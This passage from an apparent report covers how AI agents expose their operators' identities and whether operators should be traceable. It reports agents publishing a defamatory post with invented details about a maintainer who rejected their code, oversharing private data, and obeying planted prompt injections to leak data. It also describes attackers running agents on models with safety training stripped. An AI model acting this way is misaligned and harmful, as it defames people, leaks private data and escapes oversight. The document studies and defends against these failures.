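Account registration forms could also expose an operator who wants to stay anonymous. If a site asks for a recovery phone number and the operator hasn't supplied one, the agent may find the operator's own number in an old email and enter it. That number could then link the new account to the operator's other accounts, just as a number linked Tessel and Marrowby.

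An agent may also disclose private details when another agent asks for them. In *ConVerse*, Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025) had assistants plan trips, home purchases and insurance with an outside agent that asked for private details and gave plausible reasons. In the travel tasks, the outside agent obtained such details in 28% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 89% against GPT-5. Models that produced more complete plans generally disclosed more.

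Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed information unrelated to the task in 58% of attempts in the insurance tasks and 72% in the home-buying tasks. Even more often, in over 90% of attempts, it shared useful information in more detail than it should have. A real estate agent may need to know that a buyer wants a guest room, but not that the buyer's parents-in-law visit every month from Vancouver. That detail could help identify the family because it fits far fewer households than wanting a guest room does.

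Shapira and colleagues saw similar behavior in their live OpenClaw agents. They planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in an owner's email. The agent refused a stranger's direct request for the Social Security number, but when asked for the whole email, it sent everything unredacted. Another agent became suspicious of a stranger who wanted a meeting with its owner and refused to arrange one, but revealed the owner's private email address. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often agents fail like this.

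Li and colleagues inferred personal facts from the choices agents made when given ordinary requests, so a questioner doesn't have to ask for such facts.

Outsiders may also try to obtain an agent's instructions. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study refused to transfer their configuration files. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) found that asking six coding agents for their instructions produced little, but a more elaborate method recovered them almost in full. The agents' vendors had written those instructions as standard text, so they would not identify a customer. An OpenClaw agent also has SOUL.md and USER.md in its context. Extracting those files could expose the operator's own writing and facts about their life, though the study did not test this.

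### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An attacker can also place instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent may read. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a fictional banking assistant. The planted text told the agent to email the customer's details to a stranger. The attack succeeded about 20% of the time across 16 banking tasks, and about 15% of the time in a larger set of 48. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

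*Silent Egress* (2026) reports a much higher rate, with agents sending data out in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). The two studies used different agents and attacks, so this doesn't show that agents have become more vulnerable. In 95% of the successful attacks, the sensitive data left only through network requests and the agent's visible reply looked normal, so an operator who checked only the replies would have missed the leak.

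### Facts and credentials

Models often protect passwords better than other personal data. In Alizadeh and colleagues' test, every model except Llama 4 withheld the password every time when the planted instructions were to disclose only a password. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 93% of the time when the instructions were to disclose other personal data and no password. When the instructions covered a password and one other detail, most models that fell for the attack disclosed the detail but withheld the password. Adding a second detail led more models to disclose the password too.

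That caution can fail when a request for secrets doesn't look like one. In one case described in *ClawSafety* (2026), an attacker's instructions were in a file that told an agent using Claude Sonnet how to do a routine job. The agent followed them and put all five decoy secrets into an email draft.

For an operator in hiding, the models are partly wrong to protect passwords more carefully than personal details. A leaked password or access key can do immediate damage, but the operator can replace it, whereas an observer who learns about the operator's home town, divorce or illness can still use that information years later. A leaked password can also expose personal details. Someone who gets the password to an agent's mailbox can read the operator's messages there, and changing the password afterward doesn't take back what that person has read.

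## What happened when an operator kept an agent's accounts and machine separate?

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a software developer. Its operator had given it separate accounts and a separate machine, so the search for the operator is one of the few public tests of whether such separation hides an operator's identity. Most of the evidence comes from Shambaugh's post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and its three follow-ups. Although he was the target, he published his data on the agent's activity and listed the evidence against his own conclusions. Some press coverage was less reliable. Ars Technica withdrew an article about the case after its reporter used AI that invented quotations from Shambaugh.

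### The rejected code

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library that people download about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into a project. People using coding agents had been submitting many poor changes, so matplotlib now required a human who could show that they understood any new code.

A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that the account was responding to a task labeled "Good first issue", and that its profile had a row of crustacean emoji, which suggested it was run with OpenClaw. Shambaugh had written the task to give new programmers an easy way into the project. He recognized the account as an agent and closed the pull request.

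On February 11, an 1,100-word post about Shambaugh appeared on the agent's blog. The agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information. The post argued that he had rejected the code out of prejudice and insecurity, and it presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology but left the original post online. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side.

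### The search

At first nobody claimed the agent. In part 2 of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh asked for help analyzing when it was active. He then asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs.

He said the operator could stay anonymous but would have to prove control of the agent by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key on one of the agent's accounts. This would show control without revealing a name, as a message signed with Satoshi Nakamoto's private key would. It wouldn't show who had controlled the account on the day of the attack.

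Other people tried to manipulate the agent. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog described many attempted prompt injections in the agent's GitHub repositories, along with text meant to make Claude models stop responding. Shambaugh does not report that the agent revealed a name. In one GitHub comment, the agent wrote that "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", the persona's name, had deployed it. Shambaugh found the comment confused and gave it little weight. The agent may have had no other name to give. Even a plausible name would have needed checking, because agents can invent facts about their operators.

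In an anonymous statement published on the agent's blog in mid-February, the operator wrote, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize" (The Decoder, *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*).

### The operator's setup

According to the statement, the agent ran on OpenClaw in a sandboxed virtual machine and had its own accounts, so that the operator's personal data couldn't leak. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company would see everything the agent was doing.

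The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about the work. The agent set its own scheduled reminders for almost everything. The operator followed its progress on the blog and sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". No outsider has been able to check this account.

If this description is accurate, the setup separated accounts and machines and also limited what the agent could learn about its operator. The agent had no personal files to read, and such short messages would have revealed little. Luo and colleagues suspect that agents come to resemble their operators mainly through everyday use, and this agent had hardly any.

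Switching providers probably hid less than the operator hoped. The agent worked under Rathbun's name, so any provider that kept its requests could have connected that name to a customer account. Using more providers also meant that more companies could expose the connection. If each had an independent 5% chance of exposing its records, using three instead of one would raise the risk from 5% to about 14%.

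### What the activity data showed

A reader named Robert Lehmann sent Shambaugh a spreadsheet showing how to analyze the agent's GitHub activity. Shambaugh then collected a more complete set of data, which he describes in part 3 of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that period.

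One person could hardly keep that up by hand, so the data are good evidence that software did the posting. They are much weaker evidence that the software acted on its own initiative, because an operator could have sent the agent a short message at any point in the 59 hours.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose three explanations start out equally likely: the agent acted alone, the operator directed it, or a person was pretending to be an agent. Suppose an agent would produce such a stretch of activity half the time, directed or not, and a pretender 2% of the time. After seeing the activity, an observer should put the chances at 49%, 49% and 2%. The activity makes a pretender very unlikely, but it doesn't help the observer tell whether the agent acted alone or the operator directed it.

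Shambaugh also looked at what time of day the agent was active, which can suggest where a person lives. But this agent spent much of its time replying to other people, and Shambaugh thought the timing mostly reflected when GitHub users in the United States were active. An observer who mistook that pattern for the operator's own would have placed the operator in an American time zone without real evidence. Leaving out the replies probably wouldn't have helped much, since most of the remaining activity would have followed the agent's own schedule.

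### The statement and the persona file

The operator's statement gave observers a new long text to study, apparently written by the operator rather than the agent. Shambaugh compares it with the agent's posts in part 4 of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The statement had spelling errors and wandered from point to point. The agent's posts had the bold type, lists and dashes common in text from language models. The statement also had curly apostrophes, while the posts had straight ones. Word processors usually insert curly ones, so Shambaugh suspected that someone had written the statement in a word processor and pasted it into the blog.

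These differences make it more likely that a person wrote the statement, though someone could fake them all by asking a model to ramble and misspell words. The apostrophes are almost no help in identifying that person because so many people use word processors. The research on writing style suggests that the prose could help more, especially if the operator has published a lot elsewhere.

The operator also released the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. Shambaugh published a comparison with OpenClaw's default version that showed which lines were new. Some of the new lines sounded human to him, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and one that misspells "amendment". Others read more like a model's writing, and the default file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it.

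It is therefore hard to tell who wrote each line. The operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had been added or changed. But "Champion Free Speech" contains the misspelling, and models rarely misspell common words. In the copy on Shambaugh's blog, "Don't stand down" is the only line with curly apostrophes, so it may have reached the file by a different route from the others. The operator could have pasted it in, or the agent could have copied it from something it read.

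Later, the agent published more of its configuration in a post called "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out". The persona file in that post matched the operator's copy, except that the last several lines were missing. Shambaugh counts the match as evidence for the operator's story, but it is weak evidence because the operator controlled the agent and could have given it any version of the file to publish.

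### How well did the separation hold?

Neither Shambaugh nor The Decoder names the operator. Shambaugh wrote that he had found a few clues that narrowed down the operator's location and demographic, but he kept them to himself because he didn't think a witch hunt would be productive.

Shambaugh doesn't explain where he found the clues or how many people they fit, but even vague clues could help narrow down who the operator is. He estimated that OpenClaw was on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. If 300,000 people were running it and the clues fit 1 in 1,000 of them, 300 possible operators would remain. The virtual machine and separate accounts could not prevent this, and the operator now depends partly on Shambaugh's discretion.

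So people who could read the agent's posts and download its activity history did not publicly identify the operator. Nobody appears to have tried to do so through the companies involved. GitHub, the hosting company and the model providers may all have records that lead to the operator, but these sources mention no subpoena, lawsuit or police request for them.

The operator also cut the test short by coming forward six days after the attack. Nobody can tell how long the operator would otherwise have stayed hidden, or whether someone with Shambaugh's clues and fewer scruples would have found them. The search could resume, because Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record, and the agent's posts may still be there when better tools for analyzing them appear.

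### Who decided to attack Shambaugh?

Finding out who runs an account is a different problem from finding out who decided what it would post. Shambaugh considered three explanations for the attack and gave his odds for each:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence he lists for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instructions or approval | 75% | It researched and wrote long posts too quickly for a person. It apologized and attacked nobody else. |
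| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could message the agent at any time, waited six days to come forward, and may have invented the statement and persona file. |
| A person posed as an agent | 5% | No agent had been known to do this before. A study estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook. |

These odds are one well-informed person's judgment, and he could not see the operator's messages. The Moltbook estimate appears to come from Li's analysis of posting times, which does not reliably separate people from agents. Shambaugh also mentions a possible financial motive for staging the attack, since someone created a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun within two hours of the story spreading on Hacker News. He thinks the coin's creator was more likely an opportunistic stranger.

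If one of the model providers revealed which customer had been paying for MJ Rathbun, that would probably identify the operator. But it would barely change Shambaugh's odds on whether the agent acted alone or under orders, because the same customer would have been paying in either case.

To find out who made the decision, an investigator would need the operator's messages, dated versions of the persona file and a log of the session in which the agent wrote the post. None of these has to include a name. Shambaugh asked the operator for the history of the persona file, SOUL.md, and offered anonymity in return. He got a copy of the file, but no logs beyond what was already on GitHub.

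There may also have been no single moment when anyone decided on the attack. Shambaugh divides his 75% between two possibilities: the operator wrote a combative persona file with little thought for the consequences, or the agent made the file more combative through repeated edits. He thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. The file included an instruction not to let humans "bully or intimidate" the agent, and when the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Those instructions made an attack more likely, though they didn't amount to an order. Nobody disputes that the operator decided to leave the agent running for six days afterward.

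### BOSSAI

MJ Rathbun's operator avoided being named even though many people were looking for them. Another operator's separation failed because one server held nearly everything about the operation. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on November 4, 2026, describes this operator, who was in Taiwan and used 12 AI agents to target hundreds of organizations, including emergency services, banks and universities, in 11 countries.

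Acronis found the operator's own server, which at first looked like a badly configured development system, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). The server held more than 90,000 files, including stolen data, credentials, the operator's command history and the agents' conversations. The researchers concluded with high confidence that the attacker was one person in Hualien City. About 100,000 people live there, so knowing the city alone provides about 16 bits of identifying information.

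Commercial models mostly refused to help with the attacks, so the attacking agents ran almost entirely on downloaded models with their safety training removed. This kept most of the attack requests out of model providers' records. But Acronis found the operator's copy of the conversations.

People who run agents for ordinary purposes can make a similar mistake. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that many OpenClaw users had left its control page open to the internet. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly warned that a misconfigured page lets outsiders read the agent's complete configuration file, including every credential it uses. Running an agent on its own machine doesn't protect the operator if outsiders can read what is stored there.

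Taiwanese investigators took another route to the people they suspect of running BOSSAI. In September 2026, an unlicensed undertaker got into a heated argument with a dead person's family, according to a report from Taiwan's public broadcaster, *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊* (詹, 2026). Police searched him, arrested him over drugs, and then looked into how he had been learning about deaths so quickly. According to 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026), investigators compared unusual connections to the emergency services' computers with traces of network use and identified three men with technical backgrounds.

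The authorities allege that these men ran BOSSAI through rented servers abroad and that undertakers bought the stolen information to reach bereaved families first. If so, the foreign servers did not protect the hackers once a customer attracted police attention. Investigators found them through someone else who was already in trouble, as they did the LulzSec members whom Hector Monsegur helped to expose. The inquiry into the undertaker began about two months before Acronis published its findings, and the published accounts do not establish whether the company's evidence helped.

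Acronis attributed the operation to one person, but the authorities suspect three. Courts ordered two of them held in custody, and the third is free on bail. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) notes that nobody has been convicted and that Acronis' findings don't prove the three men took part in every episode. Both accounts could be right if one man ran the server and the others had different roles. Several people may also have used the same server and looked like one person in its files, so attributing an account to "its operator" could wrongly assume that there is only one.

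The server's files are much better evidence of who made the decisions than anything available about MJ Rathbun. According to *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026), the agents did not communicate directly, so the operator moved results between them by hand, often pasting one agent's report into another to continue an attack. At those points, a person chose to continue. However, Acronis found that the agents had been told not to bother the operator, who had given them that instruction. One agent found a Honduran military system and dropped it as outside its assignment. Acronis thought the system might have been a lucrative target, so the operator might well have chosen differently.

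### An operator known only by language

Researchers can learn a lot about an operation without coming close to identifying its operator. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes intrusions in Taiwan, Indonesia, mainland China and Vietnam in which the attacker used commercial AI models. The researchers describe the operator only as Chinese-speaking. More than a billion people speak Chinese, so this gives about 3 bits of information about the operator's identity, compared with 16 for Hualien City.

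In July they had described another Chinese-speaking operator who also used commercial models to break into systems. They treat the two campaigns as separate and note that the infrastructure, tools and targets all differed. These differences are a good reason not to link the campaigns, but they don't prove that two people were responsible, because one person who changed all three between campaigns would have left the same evidence.

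## Which defenses help, and should operators be traceable?

MJ Rathbun reportedly had no personal files it could reveal, while BOSSAI's server exposed nearly everything about its operator's work. Most published privacy defenses reduce what observers can find. Each works against only some observers, and researchers have measured the effects of only a few defenses.

### Giving the agent only what the task needs

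An agent can't disclose data it never received, but many tasks require some of the operator's data. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) divides such tasks between two language models. One model, the minimizer, reads the task and all of the operator's data and selects the details the task needs. The other model receives only those details and talks to the outside party. The outside party's messages never reach the minimizer, so they can't influence its selection. If the outside party asks for more, the agent can ask the operator whether to share it.

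This design is meant to resist context hijacking, in which an outsider invents a situation that would justify a disclosure. In one successful example, the outsider tells an agent booking a restaurant table that aliens have invaded and that it must reveal the user's age. Less outlandish stories also worked.

The researchers invented 20 people with 26 personal details each and had a language model decide which details were appropriate to share in each of eight tasks. The table shows results under attack for the details and tasks with the clearest answers. Each cell gives the figure for an ordinary agent, then for AirGapAgent.

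| Model | Private details protected | Needed details shared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% → 96.7% | 98.2% → 87.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% → 92.0% | 98.7% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% → 86.8% | 100% → 88.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% → 90.9% | 96.4% → 89.6% |

The ordinary Gemini Ultra agent protected 94.4% of private details without an attack, and roughly half as many under the attack. AirGapAgent restored that protection but failed to share about one in eight of the details the task required.

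Protection can fall well below these averages for some details that could identify an operator, such as names. In a harder test with open-ended questions, AirGapAgent protected Social Security numbers 99% of the time but email addresses only 66%, names 43% and genders 39%. An agent can also guess a name from an email address that contains it, so withholding the name alone may not be enough.

The minimizer also needs a precise task. When it was given only a general area, such as recommendations, instead of a specific request, such as a film for tonight, average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without hijacking. A standing instruction to run a blog about maps is similarly vague. These tests used models from 2023 and 2024 and conversations with only one question, so a newer agent in a long exchange could do better or worse.

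AirGapAgent protects the operator from the websites and other agents that the agent deals with, but the company that runs the minimizer's model still receives all the data. Its tests, like others based on contextual integrity, overlook details that are harmless individually but could single someone out in combination. However, in the shopping tests described earlier, removing unneeded details in advance rarely made agents less successful.

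### Keeping each persona's memory separate

If Tessel's agent can't open Marrowby's notes, it can't learn about the operator's celery allergy from them and mention it on the mapping blog. This reasoning seems sound, but no published experiment appears to measure how much separate memories reduce the chance that an observer links one operator's personas.

There is good indirect evidence that separate memories would help. Fairoze and colleagues found traces of a model's memories in text that mostly didn't mention them, and a memory that the model never loads can't leave such traces. A persona with its own memory would also not be exposed to most of the everyday use that Luo and colleagues suspect makes agents resemble their operators.

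Giving each agent a separate memory is less convenient for the operator, because each one has to learn the same preferences again. Separate memories also don't help if the operator types the same personal details into both agents. They protect mainly against readers and websites, but a model provider can still connect two personas that use the same API key.

### Reading posts before they go out

A person who reads each post before the agent publishes it can catch a mention of the operator's home town, but no one has published a figure for how many disclosures such a reviewer would catch.

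Suppose each post has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the operator, and a reviewer stops nine dangerous posts in ten. The chance of exposure over 1,000 posts falls from 63% to about 10%, but over 5,000 posts it is still about 39%. An agent that posts every half hour would need 48 reviews a day, which would take more than an hour and a half at two minutes each, and few people would stay attentive for long.

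A reviewer may also approve three posts that each look harmless but together identify the operator. Reviewing creates new clues, because posts appear when the operator is awake and any edits add the operator's own wording. Reviewing posts also doesn't prevent leaks through clicks or hidden network requests.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a stronger form of control, in which a person can approve individual actions from another device. Each service would also have its own key, held in hardware, so an agent couldn't paste the key into a post. The design also creates records that tie each action to the person who authorized it. Such records could have helped settle who decided to attack Shambaugh, but they would also identify the operator to anyone who obtained them.

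### Limiting what accumulates

In Lermen and colleagues' film experiment, accounts with more films in common were easier to match. This suggests that keeping a persona to one subject that the operator doesn't discuss elsewhere would make it harder for readers to link the two. But nobody has tested this as a defense.

Retiring a persona after a while is of limited use, because a successor with the same interests could be easy to recognize, as the test with divided Reddit histories suggests. The operator would also lose the first persona's reputation, which matters in open-source projects that judge contributors by their past work.

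Platforms can make it harder to collect data from many accounts. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how quickly anyone can download user data, detecting automated collection and restricting bulk exports. They say these measures "may reduce the severity" of attacks, but they tested none of them. Such limits should work best against someone who compares thousands of accounts. They would do less against a former colleague with one suspect, who needs only a few pages, or against the platform itself, which already has all the data. They also can't remove copies that people have already made, and they would hinder research such as the Moltbook study that measured how much agents reveal.

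Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about having model providers block such attacks, because each step can look like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking.

### How an unlinkable credential works

Websites often ask for a phone number or identity document to stop one person from opening thousands of accounts. An unlinkable credential can prove that someone has checked its holder without revealing who the holder is. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains a basic version that uses a blind signature, in which an issuer signs a number without seeing it.

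In a small example, all the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 55. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, but only the issuer knows the secret power, 27, that reverses the cubing.

1. The issuer checks the operator, for instance through an existing account, and agrees to sign one number.
2. The operator's software picks a random number, 23, and a secret blinding number, 2. It multiplies 23 by 2³ to get 184, which leaves a remainder of 19, and sends 19 to the issuer.
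3. The issuer raises 19 to the 27th power and returns the remainder, 24.
4. The software divides 24 by the blinding number. The result, 12, is a valid signature on 23.
5. Later, the agent shows a website the pair 23 and 12. The website cubes 12 to get 1,728, which leaves a remainder of 23, so the signature is genuine. It also checks that nobody has used 23 before.

The issuer saw 19 and 24, and the website saw 23 and 12. Even if they compare records, they can't tell whether the two pairs come from the same token. Another customer's token, the number 27 with the signature 3, fits the issuer's record equally well, because a blinding number of 8 would also have turned 27 into 19. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the secret power.

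The operator is hidden only among the issuer's other customers, so if the issuer has signed just one number, everyone involved knows whose token it is.

Single-use tokens have other drawbacks. Cloudflare points out that a website can't cancel a misbehaving user's remaining tokens, and that a person who shows the same token to two websites lets them link the visits. A newer design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, stores a hidden credit balance in the credential. The website can check whether enough credit is left and can raise or lower the balance, but it never sees the amount.

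### Credentials for agents

In May 2026, Mozilla, Cloudflare and others began designing a wider system for the web. As Mozilla (2026) describes it, a person gets an endorsement from an Anchor, a company that already knows them, such as a site where they have an account or a paid subscription. They exchange the endorsement for a credential from a Moderator, which controls access to one or more websites and trusts a list of Anchors. The Moderator learns only that the endorsement came from one of the Anchors on its list.

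*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes how an agent could use this system. The agent would present its user's credential, which wouldn't itself show whether the person or the agent was visiting. If the agent misbehaved, the Moderator could reduce the user's access without learning who the user was. Alternatively, agents could have their own Anchors. The designers want the privacy to survive even if Anchors and Moderators collude, or if someone records the exchanges now and analyzes them later with a quantum computer.

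In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) apply the same approach to automated visitors in general. They acknowledge that a website can't use it to ban a particular bot or audit its past activity, because both require knowing which bot it is. If registration is cheap, a bot can also collect several credentials and exceed its limit.

A different kind of credential is already available through AgentKit, a toolkit from World, a company that verifies that people are unique humans. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that it lets an agent prove that a real person stands behind it without revealing who. According to Unchained, it works with OpenClaw and several coding agents. But a post on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC says that websites can recognize when several agents belong to the same person. If Tessel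 and Marrowby used AgentKit on the same site, the site could link them without knowing their operator's name, and identifying the operator of one would then identify the operator of the other.

All of these credentials leave identifying clues exposed. Schlesinger and colleagues list network addresses and device details among the clues that their system doesn't hide, and leave it to the user's software to disguise the content, timing and rate of requests. Even a slow reply can suggest that the visitor has just obtained a new credential. A blog post also exposes the same facts and style whether its author registered with a phone number or a token. Tessel's name already links all the posts published under it, so making Tessel's visits unlinkable adds little. The main benefit is that a website could stop asking for the phone number.

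The web proposals are also unfinished. Rescorla and Barnes warn that theirs has had little security analysis, and Mozilla says its design still needs the same work. But Apple, for example, already uses the underlying method to authenticate people to its private cloud service without linking them to their activity.

### Which defense closes which channel

The table lists the main ways in which information about an operator escapes, including two that earlier sections covered: writing style and connection details.

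| Leakage channel | Defense | Works against | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal facts in forms and messages | Give the agent only what the task needs | Websites, other agents, readers | The minimizer's provider receives everything |
| Facts passed between personas | Separate memories | Readers, websites | A shared key, card or phone number |
| Personal facts in posts | Human review | Readers | Clicks, and facts that identify only in combination |
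| Writing style | Rewriting by a model | Readers, in part | Recognizable subjects and ideas |
| Details that build up | A narrow subject for each persona | Readers | People who already know the operator well |
| Mass matching of accounts | Platform limits on data collection | Readers without a suspect | The platform itself, and existing copies |
| Phone number or identity document | Unlinkable credentials | Websites | Content, style, timing and network address |
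| Network address and device details | A separate machine | Websites | The hosting company's customer records |

None of these defenses stops an authority that can demand records from payment, hosting and model providers. Operators who need protection from a government are therefore in a much weaker position than those who want to hide a hobby from their employer.

### The argument for traceability

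Shambaugh thinks an operator should not be able to stay hidden after an agent has hurt someone. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he calls for rules on identifying AI, holding operators liable and tracing agents to their owners, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce them.

Shambaugh compares the agent with Ars Technica, which published invented quotations attributed to him. Readers knew whom to blame, the reporter apologized, and the publication had a reputation to repair. An agent has much less to lose, because its operator can rename it, edit it or replace it with a copy. He adds that AI companies' safeguards can't solve the problem, since people can run downloaded models on their own computers.

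One argument for traceability is that it gives operators a reason to supervise their agents. Suppose an operator would owe $50,000 for a defamatory post but has only a 2% chance of being traced. The expected cost is $1,000, which may be less than the cost of proper supervision. If the chance of being traced rises to 50%, the expected cost is $25,000, and supervision is more likely to be the less expensive option.

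Several proposals would raise that chance. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of technical standards, describes credentials that bind an agent to its human or organizational owner, and reports an argument for a registry that lists an owner of record for every identity. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that agents sign their actions with a private key, leaving lasting proof of which agent acted. The signature would show whose key the agent used, but not who decided on the action.

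### The argument for pseudonymity

Anything that lets a victim trace an operator can also help someone with worse motives. Lermen and colleagues name activists, whistleblowers and abuse survivors among those who depend on anonymity, and warn that people may speak less freely if they expect to be identified. Such people may also use agents, for example to publish documents or answer messages while they sleep. Cloudflare, which helped develop signed requests for agents, opposes extending them to individual users because this would create "an unacceptable privacy risk".

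Even an operator who has done harm may face more than a fair claim for damages, such as the witch hunt that Shambaugh wanted to avoid.

Defenders of pseudonymity can also point out that courts already have ways to trace people. Nobody appears to have asked a court to identify the operator of the agent that Shambaugh called untraceable, so his case doesn't show that a court would fail. Proponents of agent IDs can reasonably reply that a lawsuit is slow and expensive, while an agent can attack many people in a day.

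Much of the disagreement comes from treating several problems as one. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks why anyone wants to identify agents. A website that wants to stop floods of spam needs to limit how much one person's agents can do, and unlinkable credentials can do this without revealing that person's name. Someone whom an agent has defamed needs a correction or compensation, and lowering the agent's credit balance provides neither, so the case for traceability is much stronger there.

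### Identity held in escrow

As a compromise, an independent body could hold operators' identities and release one only under set conditions, such as a court's finding that an agent probably broke the law. Readers and websites would see only an ID number. *Gesetzliche Kennzeichnungspflicht für KI-Agenten* (2026), a German blog post by ai-monitor, proposes something close to this. Every agent in commercial use would have an ID registered with an authority or other registry, send it with each action, and be traceable in a dispute.

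The register would be an attractive target. Moltbook's open database held details of about 17,000 owners, and a national register would hold many more, including people who had registered because the law promised them secrecy. Splitting the decryption key between two institutions would help. If each had an independent 5% chance of a breach, the chance that both parts of the key leaked would be 0.25%. But the two institutions might use the same faulty software, and one government might be able to give orders to both.

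Abuse would be harder to prevent than theft, because it could happen within the rules. A government that outlaws criticism can get a valid court order for a critic's name. A stalker or a company with something to hide could claim defamation just to find out who runs an agent. Requiring strong evidence and letting the operator contest the request anonymously would reduce such misuse, but wouldn't protect anyone from a bad law. A later government could also abuse a register it inherited.

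Many of the people whom victims most want to find would never register. ai-monitor concedes that malicious operators may simply ignore labeling rules, and BOSSAI shows that attackers can run agents on downloaded models. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 agents cause serious harm, and that 90% of the harmless agents' operators register but only 10% of the others do:

| | Registered | Unregistered |
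|---|---|---|
| Harmless agents | 89,100 | 9,900 |
| Harmful agents | 100 | 900 |

Websites that refused unregistered agents would keep out 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones, along with 9,900 harmless ones. The register would name the operators of only the other 100 harmful agents. Most of the benefit in this example comes from the barrier, and unlinkable credentials could provide a similar barrier without anyone storing a list of names. A mandatory barrier would also give malicious operators a reason to register with stolen identities, and opening the register would then identify innocent people.

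Escrow would add the most when an operator is careless. Someone who thinks of their agent as a harmless experiment might well register it, and a victim could then find them. That benefit may justify escrow for agents that sell things or handle other people's money, where customers already expect to know who they are dealing with. For agents that only publish, the benefit looks too small to justify a central list of pseudonymous speakers.

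### What the law requires

The European Union now requires disclosure that an agent is an AI, which is different from requiring disclosure of who runs it. DLA Piper (2026) explains that under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The law firm's examples include AI agents, chatbots and voice assistants. The European Commission (2026) states that the Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026.

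The transparency duty doesn't cover the operator's name. Its purpose is to help people recognize AI and to reduce deception, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). When someone assembles an agent from an open-source framework and a downloaded model, it may also be unclear who counts as the provider.

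Knowing that an attacker is an AI agent can still help the target. Shambaugh writes that he had already recognized MJ Rathbun as an agent when its long, angry post attacking him appeared, so he understood that it didn't come from an obsessive person who might hurt him. Knowing this didn't help him identify the operator, however.

Some operators have to identify themselves under laws that aren't specific to AI. EU e-commerce rules have long required online businesses to publish a name and address. Those rules would normally cover someone whose agent runs a shop in the EU, but not a hobbyist with a coding agent.

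In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. He also wants agents to act as fiduciaries, which would require them to put their users' interests first. His bill is still a proposal, so it doesn't yet require anyone to register an agent or reveal who runs it.
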